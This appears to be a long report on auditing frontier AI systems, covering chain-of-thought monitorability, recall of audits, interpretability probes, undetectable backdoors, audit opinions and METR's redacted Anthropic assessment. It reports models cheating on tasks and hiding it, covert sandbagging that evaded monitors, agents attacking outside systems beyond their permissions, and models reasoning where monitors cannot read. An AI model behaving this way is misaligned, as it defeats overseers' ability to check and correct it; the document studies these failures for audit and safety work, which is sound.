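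| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each method measures something slightly different. Counting cheating as failure probably underestimates the model, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks. Counting them as successes measures how well the model gets a high score by any available means. METR didn't consider any of the three measurements robust. It still concluded that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, but based this on the general trend in AI and on other test results OpenAI had supplied.

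The model's cheating and concealment were fairly overt, and OpenAI had noticed and passed on cases from its own internal use. METR took this as a reassuring sign that OpenAI would also catch something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. But it said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

The reassurance looked weaker within three weeks, when OpenAI's monitoring failed to catch the Hugging Face attack. That attack mostly involved a different model, but it was much more serious than cheating on a programming test.

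METR's worry already applies to Astra, which misbehaved much less than GPT-5.6 Sol in most of OpenAI's tests. Apollo Research also found low rates of misconduct in its own tests of Astra, but concluded that they weren't substantial evidence either way because Astra's evaluation awareness was high and the testing period was short. Apollo had already declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February, according to its *Scheming research*.

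### What a clean assessment is worth

If an assessment of a new model finds nothing serious, either the model has no serious flaws or the assessment missed them. To judge which is more likely, an auditor needs to know the assessment's recall, which is the share of existing flaws it finds. Nobody knows the recall for flaws that arise in ordinary training, because nobody has a complete list of those flaws to check against. Planted flaws provide only a rough guide. In AuditBench, recall on them ranged from about 22% to 51%, depending on how the models had learned the behaviour. Recall could be even lower if a model recognises the tests. On this argument, a clean assessment of a current model is weak evidence that the model is safe.

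The usual reply is that pieces of weak evidence are stronger when combined. OpenAI uses fixed tests, observation of real use and auditing agents, and says the three together provide stronger evidence than any one alone. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows when this is true.

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious hidden flaw. The auditor runs a test that flags 50% of flawed models and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. Out of 100 models like this one, 20 would be flawed, and 10 of those would pass. Of the 80 sound models, 72 would pass. So 82 models would pass, and 10 of them, or about 12%, would be flawed. One clean result therefore lowers the auditor's estimate from 20% to about 12%.

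Now suppose the model passes three such tests, and that the tests miss flaws independently of one another. Only 2.5 of the 20 flawed models would pass all three, compared with about 58 of the 80 sound ones, so the estimate falls to 4%. Three mediocre tests can therefore reduce the estimate a lot, but the result depends heavily on their recall and on whether they do miss flaws independently.

| Recall of each test | Estimate after three clean results, if the tests fail separately | Estimate if all three tests always give the same result |
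|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.3% | 5% |
| 50% | 4% | 12% |
| 20% | 15% | 18% |
| 10% | 20% | 20% |

(All rows assume a starting estimate of 20% and false alarms on 10% of sound models.)

In the bottom row, the tests flag flawed models no more often than sound ones, so passing any number of them is no evidence that a model is sound. An auditor who knows only that recall is between 10% and 80% can only place the estimate between 0.3% and 20%. The argument from unknown recall is therefore correct that a clean result can't support a precise estimate, but the result still lowers the estimate whenever recall is above the false-alarm rate.

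In this example, a failed test changes the estimate more than a passed one. If the model passes two of the three tests and fails the other, and the tests' errors are independent, the estimate rises from 20% to 28%, so an auditor shouldn't dismiss the failure because of the two passes.

Some evidence suggests that different auditing methods miss different behaviors. In AuditBench, an agent given Petri's summaries did slightly worse overall than one with only chat, but it identified models that deferred to users too readily in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 for the chat-only agent. For models that withheld information to protect animals, the agent with summaries succeeded in 37 attempts and the chat-only agent in 60. An auditor who used both methods would catch more than with either alone.

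But some causes of failure affect many tests at once. A model that recognises one artificial scenario will probably recognise others, so running ten of them may add little to running three. Adding more auditors built on related models may also add little. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that such auditors did most of the evaluating in Anthropic's assessment of that model.

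Adding a test that would fail for a different reason from the existing ones is better than adding another of the same kind. Searching the training data doesn't depend on how the model behaves, so evaluation awareness can't spoil it. Evaluation awareness affects observations of real use much less than it affects artificial tests, but those observations can't show how the model would respond to opportunities that haven't come up.

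Alex Mallen of Redwood Research has doubts about such tests, but he told NPR that there is now "pretty strong evidence" that current AI systems don't game their tasks for a very long-term goal. Tests, real incidents and the July transcripts mostly support his view. However, much of that evidence comes from models whose chains of thought were fairly informative, and OpenAI reports that Astra's chains of thought reveal less about its misconduct than GPT-5.6 Sol's did.

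## How a system's opacity changes what an audit must cover

A system is opaque to the extent that an auditor cannot tell from the available evidence why it acted as it did or what it would do in other situations. An auditor who can't read why an agent acted has to watch many more runs to learn as much as one who can. The drop in how much Astra's chains of thought reveal is therefore a problem for auditors even if the model behaves better than its predecessor.

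### Where opacity comes from

A model's internal workings are opaque because nobody designed them, and an engineer who reads the weights learns almost nothing about what the model will do.

A model's reasoning is opaque when its chain of thought is missing, is unreadable or misrepresents how the model reasoned. Leading models have so far mostly reasoned in text that people can follow. This is a lucky result of how developers build and train them, and models designed differently might not reason this way.

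A developer can also make a system opaque to auditors by withholding readable evidence. According to OpenAI, Apollo Research had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, so it could compare Astra's evaluation awareness only with that of the older GPT-5.5. AISI received summaries of Astra's reasoning through the same interface as users, and up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated hacking runs. Brundage and colleagues accept that developers often have good reasons for secrecy. They suggest showing some material to only part of the audit team, on the developer's premises, or having an AI system summarise material too sensitive to share.

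It matters to an auditor whether a system is opaque because its developer withholds evidence or because its internal workings are hard to read. A developer can release evidence quickly, but nobody yet knows how to make a model's internal workings fully readable. The two causes can be hard to tell apart. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites media reports that Astra has a "looped transformer" design, which lets a model do more reasoning before it writes anything down. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Without knowing the design, an auditor can't tell whether a short chain of thought means the model reasoned very little or reasoned where nobody could read it.

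### Coverage and recognition

A simple model shows how opacity and coverage interact. If an auditor picks runs at random, the share of bad acts it finds is

share found = coverage × recognition,

where coverage is the share of activity examined and recognition is the chance that the auditor recognises a bad act in a run it examines. An auditor that examines everything but recognises only 30% of bad acts finds 30% of them. One that examines 40% of the activity and recognises 90% finds 36%.

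The share found can't exceed either coverage or recognition, so an auditor usually gains most by improving whichever is lower. The auditor with full coverage gains nothing by reading more. For the other auditor, each extra percentage point of coverage adds 0.9 points to the share found, while an extra point of recognition adds only 0.4.

Agents conceal some bad acts, and those are the hardest to recognise. The model omits this important difference by assuming that every bad act is equally easy to recognise. Suppose that agents commit 100 bad acts, 80 openly and 20 with some effort at concealment. One auditor sees only actions, but for every run, while another also reads the reasoning, but for only 40% of runs. The recognition rates below are invented, and they average to the 30% and 90% above.

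| | Actions only, all runs | Actions and reasoning, 40% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition of open acts | 36% | 95% |
| Recognition of concealed acts | 6% | 70% |
| Open acts found, out of 80 | 28.8 | 30.4 |
| Concealed acts found, out of 20 | 1.2 | 5.6 |
| All acts found | 30 | 36 |

The totals are fairly close, but the auditor who reads reasoning finds nearly five times as many concealed acts. Suppose the model starts leaving concealed acts out of its reasoning too, and both auditors then recognise only 6% of them. The second auditor's total drops only from 36 to about 31, but it now finds about half a concealed act on average. Anyone who watched only the total would probably not realise how much worse the auditor had become at finding concealed acts.

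The share of serious acts that a reader recognises also affects what a clean sample can establish. If the reader finds no serious act in 3,000 transcripts, the rule of three puts an upper limit of 0.1% on the share of runs with one, provided the reader recognises every such act. Otherwise, the auditor has to divide the limit by the recognition rate. At 30% recognition the limit rises to 0.33%, and at 6% it rises to 1.7%. To restore the 0.1% limit at 6% recognition, the auditor would have to read 50,000 transcripts.

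### Inferring what a system would do elsewhere

Suppose two agents each find a colleague's password in a file, and neither uses it. One writes that it left the password alone because it belongs to someone else, and the other because the account probably has an alarm on it. An auditor who reads these reasons would expect the second agent to use a password on an account without an alarm. An auditor who sees just the actions can conclude only that neither agent used the password it found.

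An auditor who can't see why a system acts as it does can therefore draw conclusions only about the kinds of case tested, and has to test many more of them. Suppose a developer uses a model for ten kinds of task, with six sets of tools and three levels of supervision, which makes 180 combinations. Showing that the model behaves badly in no more than 1% of runs takes 300 clean runs per combination, or 54,000 in total. If the auditor could see the model's reasons, and they consistently showed that only the level of supervision affected its decisions, about 900 runs would be enough to cover the three levels.

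An auditor can sometimes work out a system's reason for acting by experiment instead of by reading it, as Apollo did when it told Astra what the false data labels would lead to. But that took 20,000 extra runs for one behaviour in one scenario.

If a system's stated reasons are false, as the talk of self-preservation in the blackmail experiments seems to have been, they don't reduce the amount of testing an audit needs. A misleading chain of thought is probably worse for forecasting than none, because an auditor without one at least knows to keep testing.

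### What each level of access adds

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classifies audits by what the auditor can access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access covers the weights, the activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it runs) and the ability to train the model further. Grey-box access is anything in between. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and uses the system, such as code, training data and internal test results. The chain of thought should now be its own category, between the outputs and the internals.

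An auditor who sees only a system's outputs can prove that the system has a failure but not that it has none. The auditor also can't examine the system's parts separately. If a chat service refuses to help someone make a weapon, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter around it, and the filter would give no protection if someone stole the model without it.

Some researchers think that outputs are often enough for an audit. In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and full access to crash-testing it and inspecting every component. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice. That is reasonable for a program that screens job applications, but the guarantee doesn't hold for an agent that recognises tests, because it may behave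 differently when tested.

An auditor who can also read the chain of thought can often tell a mistake from a choice. The July transcripts showed that some agents knew Hugging Face was off limits, which no network log could have shown. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave misleading hints to models whose weights are public. In 55.4% of the cases where a model's reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence, the final answer did not, so someone reading only the answers would have missed it.

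Access to a model's internals lets an auditor search for failures much more efficiently. A program can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output and use this to construct inputs that make the model fail. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from applying this method to an open model and trying the resulting inputs on the closed ones. Auditors can also train the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities, which worked best in AISI's sandbagging exercise.

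A model's internals can occasionally provide evidence that a fault is absent, which its outputs can't. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If a user has mentioned being conservative or liberal, and no classifier can tell which from the model's activations, then the model probably isn't tracking the user's politics and so can't adjust its answers to suit them. This evidence is inconclusive because an auditor can only try the classifiers it has, and another might succeed.

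Training history helps auditors explain where a tendency came from and decide what to test next, but it can't replace the tests. Cen and colleagues point out that the same data can produce a hiring system that discriminates or one that doesn't, depending on how the developer uses the data. Still, a developer's records can reveal a shortcut that outsiders wouldn't think to look for, such as a decision to collect human judgements from an unrepresentative group.

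A developer can give auditors deeper access without letting them copy the model's weights. Under what Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access, auditors run any analysis they like on the developer's machines. In one version, auditors write their tests on a mock model and the developer runs them on the real one. Some innocent-looking results could still be used to reconstruct the weights, so the developer needs a way to object to particular requests, and someone other than the developer should decide whether the objection is fair.

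### How far auditors can rely on the chain of thought

Davies and Bearman say chain-of-thought monitoring depends on five conditions, and the later ones hardly matter if an early one fails. The model must need written reasoning for complex work, people must be able to read that reasoning, and it must reflect what the model computed. A monitor must then detect harmful behaviour from the reasoning, and do so better than it could from actions alone.

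All five held up fairly well until recently. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the July agents if it had been running on them. The most important change since then came with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, had more control over its chain of thought, and included less incriminating information in it. OpenAI concluded that auditors need techniques "beyond examining the model's chain of thought".

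OpenAI measured this by having Astra do a task and then having a second model, the monitor, answer a question about what Astra had done. In some tests, OpenAI gave Astra a hint and asked the monitor whether the hint had influenced Astra's answer. OpenAI compared monitors that could see only the chain of thought, only the actions, or both.

| What the monitor could see | How Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
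|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Harder to monitor at most lengths of reasoning; the gap narrowed when the reasoning was longer |
| Actions only | Easier to monitor |
| Both | Harder to monitor at most lengths |

Most of the drop came from shorter chains of thought, including more that were empty or nearly empty. Monitors that saw only actions did better, but this is less encouraging than it looks, since in one test Astra was easier to catch because it was worse at hiding a violation.

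Astra also needs written reasoning less than Sol does. AISI tested both models on competition mathematics problems without letting them write out any reasoning. Astra had a 50% success rate on problems that would take a skilled person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. Some of the increase may not be real if Astra had seen similar problems in training, and AISI did not directly test whether Astra evades monitors. But an act that takes a person half an hour to think through could be serious.

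Controllability, a model's ability to shape its chain of thought on request, rose as well. OpenAI gave models harmless instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. For chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. An auditor can no longer assume that a model with this ability couldn't use it to hide something, though the model won't necessarily do so.

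The strongest remaining evidence that monitoring the chain of thought works comes from tasks that require long reasoning. OpenAI gave Astra hard mathematics problems to solve secretly during a programming job, and chose problems that Astra could solve only by writing out its reasoning. A monitor with access to everything detected the mathematics every time. Earlier research by Emmons and colleagues, described in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), also found that models struggle to evade monitors on tasks that require written reasoning. A monitor that looks for harmful plans can therefore probably still detect those that require long reasoning.

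*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on three difficult datasets. Monitors failed on some chains of thought that the model had needed to reach its answer. A larger model may behave differently, but the result shows that monitoring isn't guaranteed to work just because a model needs its chain of thought.

Davies and Bearman list three ways in which readable reasoning can be untrue, and a test for each. First, the model may reach an answer and generate a justification afterward, which auditors can detect by planting a cue that influences the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Second, the text may help the model compute without describing the computation, so auditors alter the text and check whether performance drops as expected. Third, the exact wording may carry a hidden meaning, in which case paraphrasing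 the text should reduce performance. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, 11.8% of the answers influenced by a hint came with no mention of that influence anywhere, even in the reasoning.

Other developers report milder problems. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind found its Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than its past models but still legible and informative, and Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its Mythos models. Davies and Bearman checked what the three companies had disclosed by mid-October 2026 against five indicators, one for each condition. No company reported all five, though each indicator was reported by at least one. The companies use different tests on private data, so outsiders can't repeat the measurements or compare the models properly.

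OpenAI justified releasing Astra partly by saying that it respects restrictions more often than Sol does. That may be true, but some of the evidence comes from the same kind of monitor that now works less well. When OpenAI replayed its staff's coding tasks, the monitor raised less than half as many serious flags for Astra as for Sol. If both models had misbehaved equally often, the monitor's recall on Astra would have to be less than half its recall on Sol. That seems a large drop, but a smaller one would still account for part of the apparent improvement. An auditor could check whether recall fell by planting the same known violations in both models' transcripts, with reasoning in each model's usual style.

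### Interpretability as audit evidence

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model. If it worked well enough, auditors would no longer need the model to write down its reasons. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to recognise a pattern in the model's activations, such as the one that appears when the model makes a false statement. A more ambitious method uses sparse autoencoders to split the activations into thousands of features, which researchers then try to interpret.

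Probes have done very well in some favourable cases. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested probes on models they had trained to misbehave whenever a trigger appeared. A probe built from generic questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, separated the triggered cases from the ordinary ones almost perfectly. But the researchers cautioned that a tendency that arose naturally might not stand out as clearly.

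Interpretability has had mixed results in exercises with planted flaws. Some of the teams that found the hidden objective in Anthropic's 2025 exercise used sparse autoencoders, but methods based on internal activity produced false leads in both AISI's exercise and AuditBench. So far, interpretability seems more useful for suggesting where to look for a flaw than for confirming one. Its clearest contribution has been to detecting a model's awareness that it is being evaluated, which Anthropic's Mythos 5 didn't always state.

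*Why Models Know But Don't Say* suggests monitoring activations to catch the 11.8% of cases that leave no trace in the text, and OpenAI is investigating this as an alternative to reading the chain of thought. Before relying on a probe, an auditor should test it on new examples with known answers, including some from situations unlike those in its training data. Even a well-tested probe detects only the concept it was trained to detect. Casper and colleagues observe that a thorough understanding of a model's computations would let auditors predict its behaviour across broad classes of inputs. But at the time of their paper, researchers had reached that understanding only for simple tasks, and explaining a whole leading model remains far harder.

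### Backdoors that auditors can't feasibly detect

Some faults would stay hidden even from an auditor with access to all of a model's weights. A backdoor is a mechanism planted in a model that changes its behaviour when an input contains a secret signal. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor that the bank's tests don't detect, then sells a service that makes a tiny change to any customer's application, such as to the last digits of the amount, so that the program approves it.

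One type of backdoor can be planted in any model, and an auditor who can only run tests can't feasibly detect it. It responds only to inputs that carry a valid digital signature, which nobody can feasibly produce without a secret key. An auditor who found a triggering input by testing would in effect have forged a signature. The proof that the backdoor is undetectable doesn't cover auditors who can inspect the model's internals.

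Another construction covers an auditor who has the complete network and the training data. It applies to simple networks that begin with randomly chosen weights. The trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the supposedly random numbers. Even with the auditor's access, no efficient program can tell the resulting network from an honestly trained one.

The result assumes that the trainer is malicious and that the auditor has realistic computing power, since an unlimited search could succeed. It also assumes that certain mathematical problems, including some that underpin modern cryptography, are as hard as experts believe. Finally, the network must have a single hidden layer and weights that come from a known random distribution. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that pre-trained models don't meet the condition on weights, because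 nobody can write down the distribution their weights came from. Other researchers have extended the idea to language models in theory, but only with a cryptographic technique that is still impractical.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa removed some of these limits in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026). Their method works on networks with many layers, and the tampered and untampered versions are so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power would hardly help to tell them apart. The person who planted the backdoor can take any input and find a very different one that the network treats as almost the same. In a small demonstration on a set of clothing pictures, they planted a backdoor that let them heavily alter a picture of a boot while barely changing the network's internal summary of it.

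This result also has conditions. The first layer must be random, compress the input and stay fixed during training. The leading language models don't have a first layer like this. The later layers can't greatly amplify or shrink changes in their input, and the model's inputs must be whole numbers within a limited range. Bogdanov and colleagues also note that in one of the 2022 constructions, someone without the key could manipulate the model even more effectively than someone with it, so a backdoor can evidently be undetectable without giving its owner any special power.

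Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to assume the risk of a backdoor. Nobody has proved this for the way today's largest models are trained, so for them it is a warning about what a malicious developer or employee might be able to do. The conclusion also concerns deliberate sabotage, but auditors have a better chance of finding a habit of cheating that develops by accident in training, because nobody has used cryptography to hide it.

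An auditor who wants to rule out a planted backdoor has to cover the training as well as the finished model. A trainer could prove that it ran the agreed procedure, using random numbers that the auditor supplied. Both sides would have to agree on the procedure in advance, and the proof would take much more computing than the training itself. Adding random noise to every input can disable a backdoor without finding it, but only if the defender knows roughly how large the secret input changes that trigger it are. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that some backdoors survive a little extra training.

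### Whether permissions and logs can make up for opacity

A bank can limit what each cashier withdraws, record every transaction and require a second signature for large sums, all without knowing what its cashiers are thinking. An AI developer could perhaps use similar controls on a system whose reasoning it can't follow. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) argues that outsiders can audit a system that is neither transparent nor explainable if they have documentation, traceable data and access to logs, though it also counts technical opacity among the main obstacles.

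This approach has strengths. An agent without a network connection can't attack another company, whatever its goals. Auditors can test a permission directly, without trusting anything the model writes. OpenAI also found that many highly destructive acts are incriminating enough for a monitor to flag from the actions alone. Monitors already recognize such acts at a high rate, so a monitor with complete logs would find nearly all of them.

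But the approach fails when the agent has permission to do the harmful act. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal had permission to visit the site. A stricter rule might have stopped it from sending commands to the server, but somebody would have had to think of it beforehand.

Sandbagging and bad safety research are harder still to detect, because an auditor has to judge how well the agent did the work. An agent that does poor work breaks no access rule, and its log looks like that of an agent that found the task difficult. OpenAI told Astra and Sol to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and their accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. The first layer of the company's own monitoring system could see everything the models wrote but caught almost none of the sandbagging, so in terms of the simple model, coverage was complete and recognition was close to zero. When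 OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a specialised monitor that read only its reasoning caught less than 11% of the cases, though the same monitor caught nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

Restrictions can also fail, as OpenAI's did in July. An auditor therefore has to test them against agents that are trying to escape them, and keep testing as the agents improve. An agent can search for weaknesses thousands of times a night, which is one reason that comparing agents to cashiers makes the risk seem smaller than it is.

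Developers also have a commercial reason to loosen permissions, since an agent that has to ask before every step saves little time. Logs of an agent that could never send money can't show what it would do with a company bank account. An auditor who understands a model's reasons for acting may be able to forecast how it would use a new permission before the developer grants it, but an auditor who has relied on restrictions has to start again each time the developer relaxes one.

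## Writing the audit opinion and acting on it

An auditor finishes with findings of very uneven quality, such as a nearly complete record, a clean sample, and a monitor that misses one act in five, but most readers will look only at the conclusion. Financial auditors handle the same problem by choosing among four standard opinions.

### Four kinds of opinion

A clean opinion means the auditor had enough evidence and found the accounts fair in all material respects. An error is material if it could change the decision of someone who relies on the accounts. If the opinion isn't clean, its type depends on whether the auditor found an error or couldn't get enough evidence, and on how much of the accounts the problem affects.

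| | Problem confined to one part | Problem affects the whole |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor found a material error | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get the evidence | Qualified opinion | Refusal to give an opinion, called a disclaimer |

In an AI audit, a clean opinion is appropriate when the claim is narrow and the evidence fully covers it. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an auditor who repeats a developer's own capability tests and confirms that the developer followed its release procedure. No auditor could currently give a clean opinion that a model never works against its developer.

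In a qualified opinion, the auditor accepts most of a claim and states the exception. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) comes close to one. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

An adverse opinion rejects the claim. If OpenAI had claimed in July that agents under test could not affect anyone outside the test environment, an auditor who knew about the break-in would have had to give one.

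An auditor should disclaim an opinion when it can't judge the claim at all. Apollo Research did something similar when it declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. But a developer expecting an adverse opinion might prefer a disclaimer, and could get one by withholding records. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without good reason. They cite two financial auditing standards, ISA 705 and the PCAOB's AS 3105, but under those standards missing evidence leads to a qualified opinion or a disclaimer, not a presumption of wrongdoing. An auditor of AI systems could at least name the records it didn't get and say which of its findings those records might have overturned.

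### AI Assurance Levels

The type of opinion doesn't tell readers how hard the auditor looked. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this.

| Level | Duration | Access | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, its chain of thought, and a few internal documents | Some; the auditor takes most company statements at face value |
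| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to internals, samples of training logs, computing records, past incidents, staff interviews | Catches negligence and selective reporting, but probably not sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Conclusions very likely true, unless the company deceives the auditor with great skill |
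| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections by several teams | Holds even against a well-funded company that is trying to cheat |

The assurance level describes the audit, not the company, so an auditor could have high assurance that a developer's safeguards are terrible. Some professions wouldn't count an AAL-1 assessment as an audit. AAL-4 draws on arms control, and Brundage and colleagues think a safety agreement between the United States and China might need it.

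A January 2026 paper put the best existing practice at AAL-1. It recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It projected that AAL-2 would become feasible by mid-2026 and that, with heavy investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027.

Practice has since moved part of the way to AAL-2. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI fit AAL-1. Apollo Research's four months there, with access to training rewards and code, look more like AAL-2. METR's access at Anthropic probably goes further, but it excludes model architecture. AAL-3 would require several auditors with authority to look at anything. The levels describe audits of whole companies, whereas most current assessments cover only one or two questions about a company.

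Brundage and colleagues guess, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. These figures may be too low for audits of what agents did. In the July investigation, the computing credits for reading about 1,300 transcripts cost $400,000.

### An opinion and an overstated version of it

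Financial auditors match their wording to the depth of their work. After a full audit they say that the accounts are fair, but after a shorter review they say only that nothing came to their attention to suggest otherwise. An AI auditor looking for misconduct should nearly always use the second wording.

> We looked for steps by agents running on models A, B and C to disable, evade or mislead the developer's controls between 1 September and 30 November 2026. We included training, testing and everyday use, but only runs that could affect something outside their own sandbox. The developer stored 12 million transcripts of these runs, covering 95% of the computing time the runs used. A monitor read all the transcripts, and our staff read every one it flagged, plus a random 3,000 it did not flag. The monitor caught 160 of the 200 violations we had planted. We found no genuine violation. We qualify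 this opinion because the developer refused us the records of one contractor's cluster, which may explain part of the missing 5%. From our random sample, we cannot rule out violations in up to 0.1% of the unflagged transcripts, or about 12,000, and the true limit is higher if our readers failed to recognise some. We did not test how the models would use new tools, or look for deliberately poor work. The developer removed two passages about its training methods from this report, neither of which affected our conclusion. We give moderate assurance (AAL-2). This opinion lapses on 28 February 2027, or as soon as the developer changes the models' weights, tools or permissions.

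The same audit could also produce this:

> In a comprehensive three-month audit, our experts reviewed all 12 million transcripts of the developer's AI systems. We found no evidence that any model had tried to subvert human control. The audit confirms that the developer's models are aligned and its safeguards effective.

The second version would mislead people because much of it is nearly true. A monitor reviewed all 12 million transcripts, but it missed one in five planted violations. The second version also calls three models "the developer's AI systems" and omits the refused records. Its last sentence is unsupported because the auditor never tested whether the safeguards would stop an agent that tried to get past them. It also has no expiry date, so the developer could still quote the opinion after replacing all three models.

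A developer's press office will probably write something like the second version even if the auditor wrote the first. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a company could publish a summary with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair. They would also let the company correct factual errors in a draft, but record its objections so that readers can see how the auditor handled them.

The expiry condition is difficult to get right. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed on how large a change in a system should trigger a new review. If every small update ended an opinion, some opinions would last only days. It seems more sensible to tie expiry to changes that could affect the claim. Giving the system permission to send email should end the invented opinion, but correcting the spelling in a menu should not.

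### METR's report on the pace of AI development at Anthropic

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November 2026, but readers couldn't see the best evidence for its conclusion. METR had spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was advancing faster inside Anthropic, and whether AI itself was the reason. Its main finding was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying that it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace.

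The public evidence comes mainly from an index that combines many benchmark scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been gaining on this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and that including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4.

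METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR found these answers hard to interpret, and it had criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a similar survey. It saw nothing that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year, though its view of the possible obstacles changed several times as it learned more.

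METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible obstacles and a detailed description of the data METR had seen. METR could state its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR wrote that "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal".

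Readers have to check what a redaction statement covers, because its presence alone means little. In its report on the pilot with four companies, METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, but in November it had to say nearly the opposite.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He gave two reasons for them: the material is commercially sensitive, and explaining what is driving the speedup could help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. The second reason is plausible but has no obvious limit, because almost any good evidence about how AI speeds up research would help someone trying to speed it up.

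Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but preferred a redacted report to none. He wants Congress to see the full version and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) focuses on an earlier difference between public and private information. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR used the private figures to calculate that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and judged that the public report had understated the acceleration overall.

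The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at about that point. The policy counts progress as dramatically accelerated when it is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and when AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met it. She works at METR, but she took no part in the assessment and had seen only the same redacted text as everyone else.

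Readers who don't trust METR's estimate have only the benchmark index to rely on, and it shows almost no acceleration under some methods. Outsiders can't redo the calculation because some of the models are unreleased. METR didn't have unrestricted access to those models, so it also relied partly on Anthropic's figures.

A second auditor could read all 100 pages and say whether it would have reached the same conclusion, without revealing anything to competitors. Brundage and colleagues propose sending the full report to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and having an arbitrator settle disputes about redactions. Anthropic could also publish the missing evidence after a delay. That would partly answer both of McCandlish's concerns, since research methods in this field go out of date quickly.

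### What turns a finding into a change

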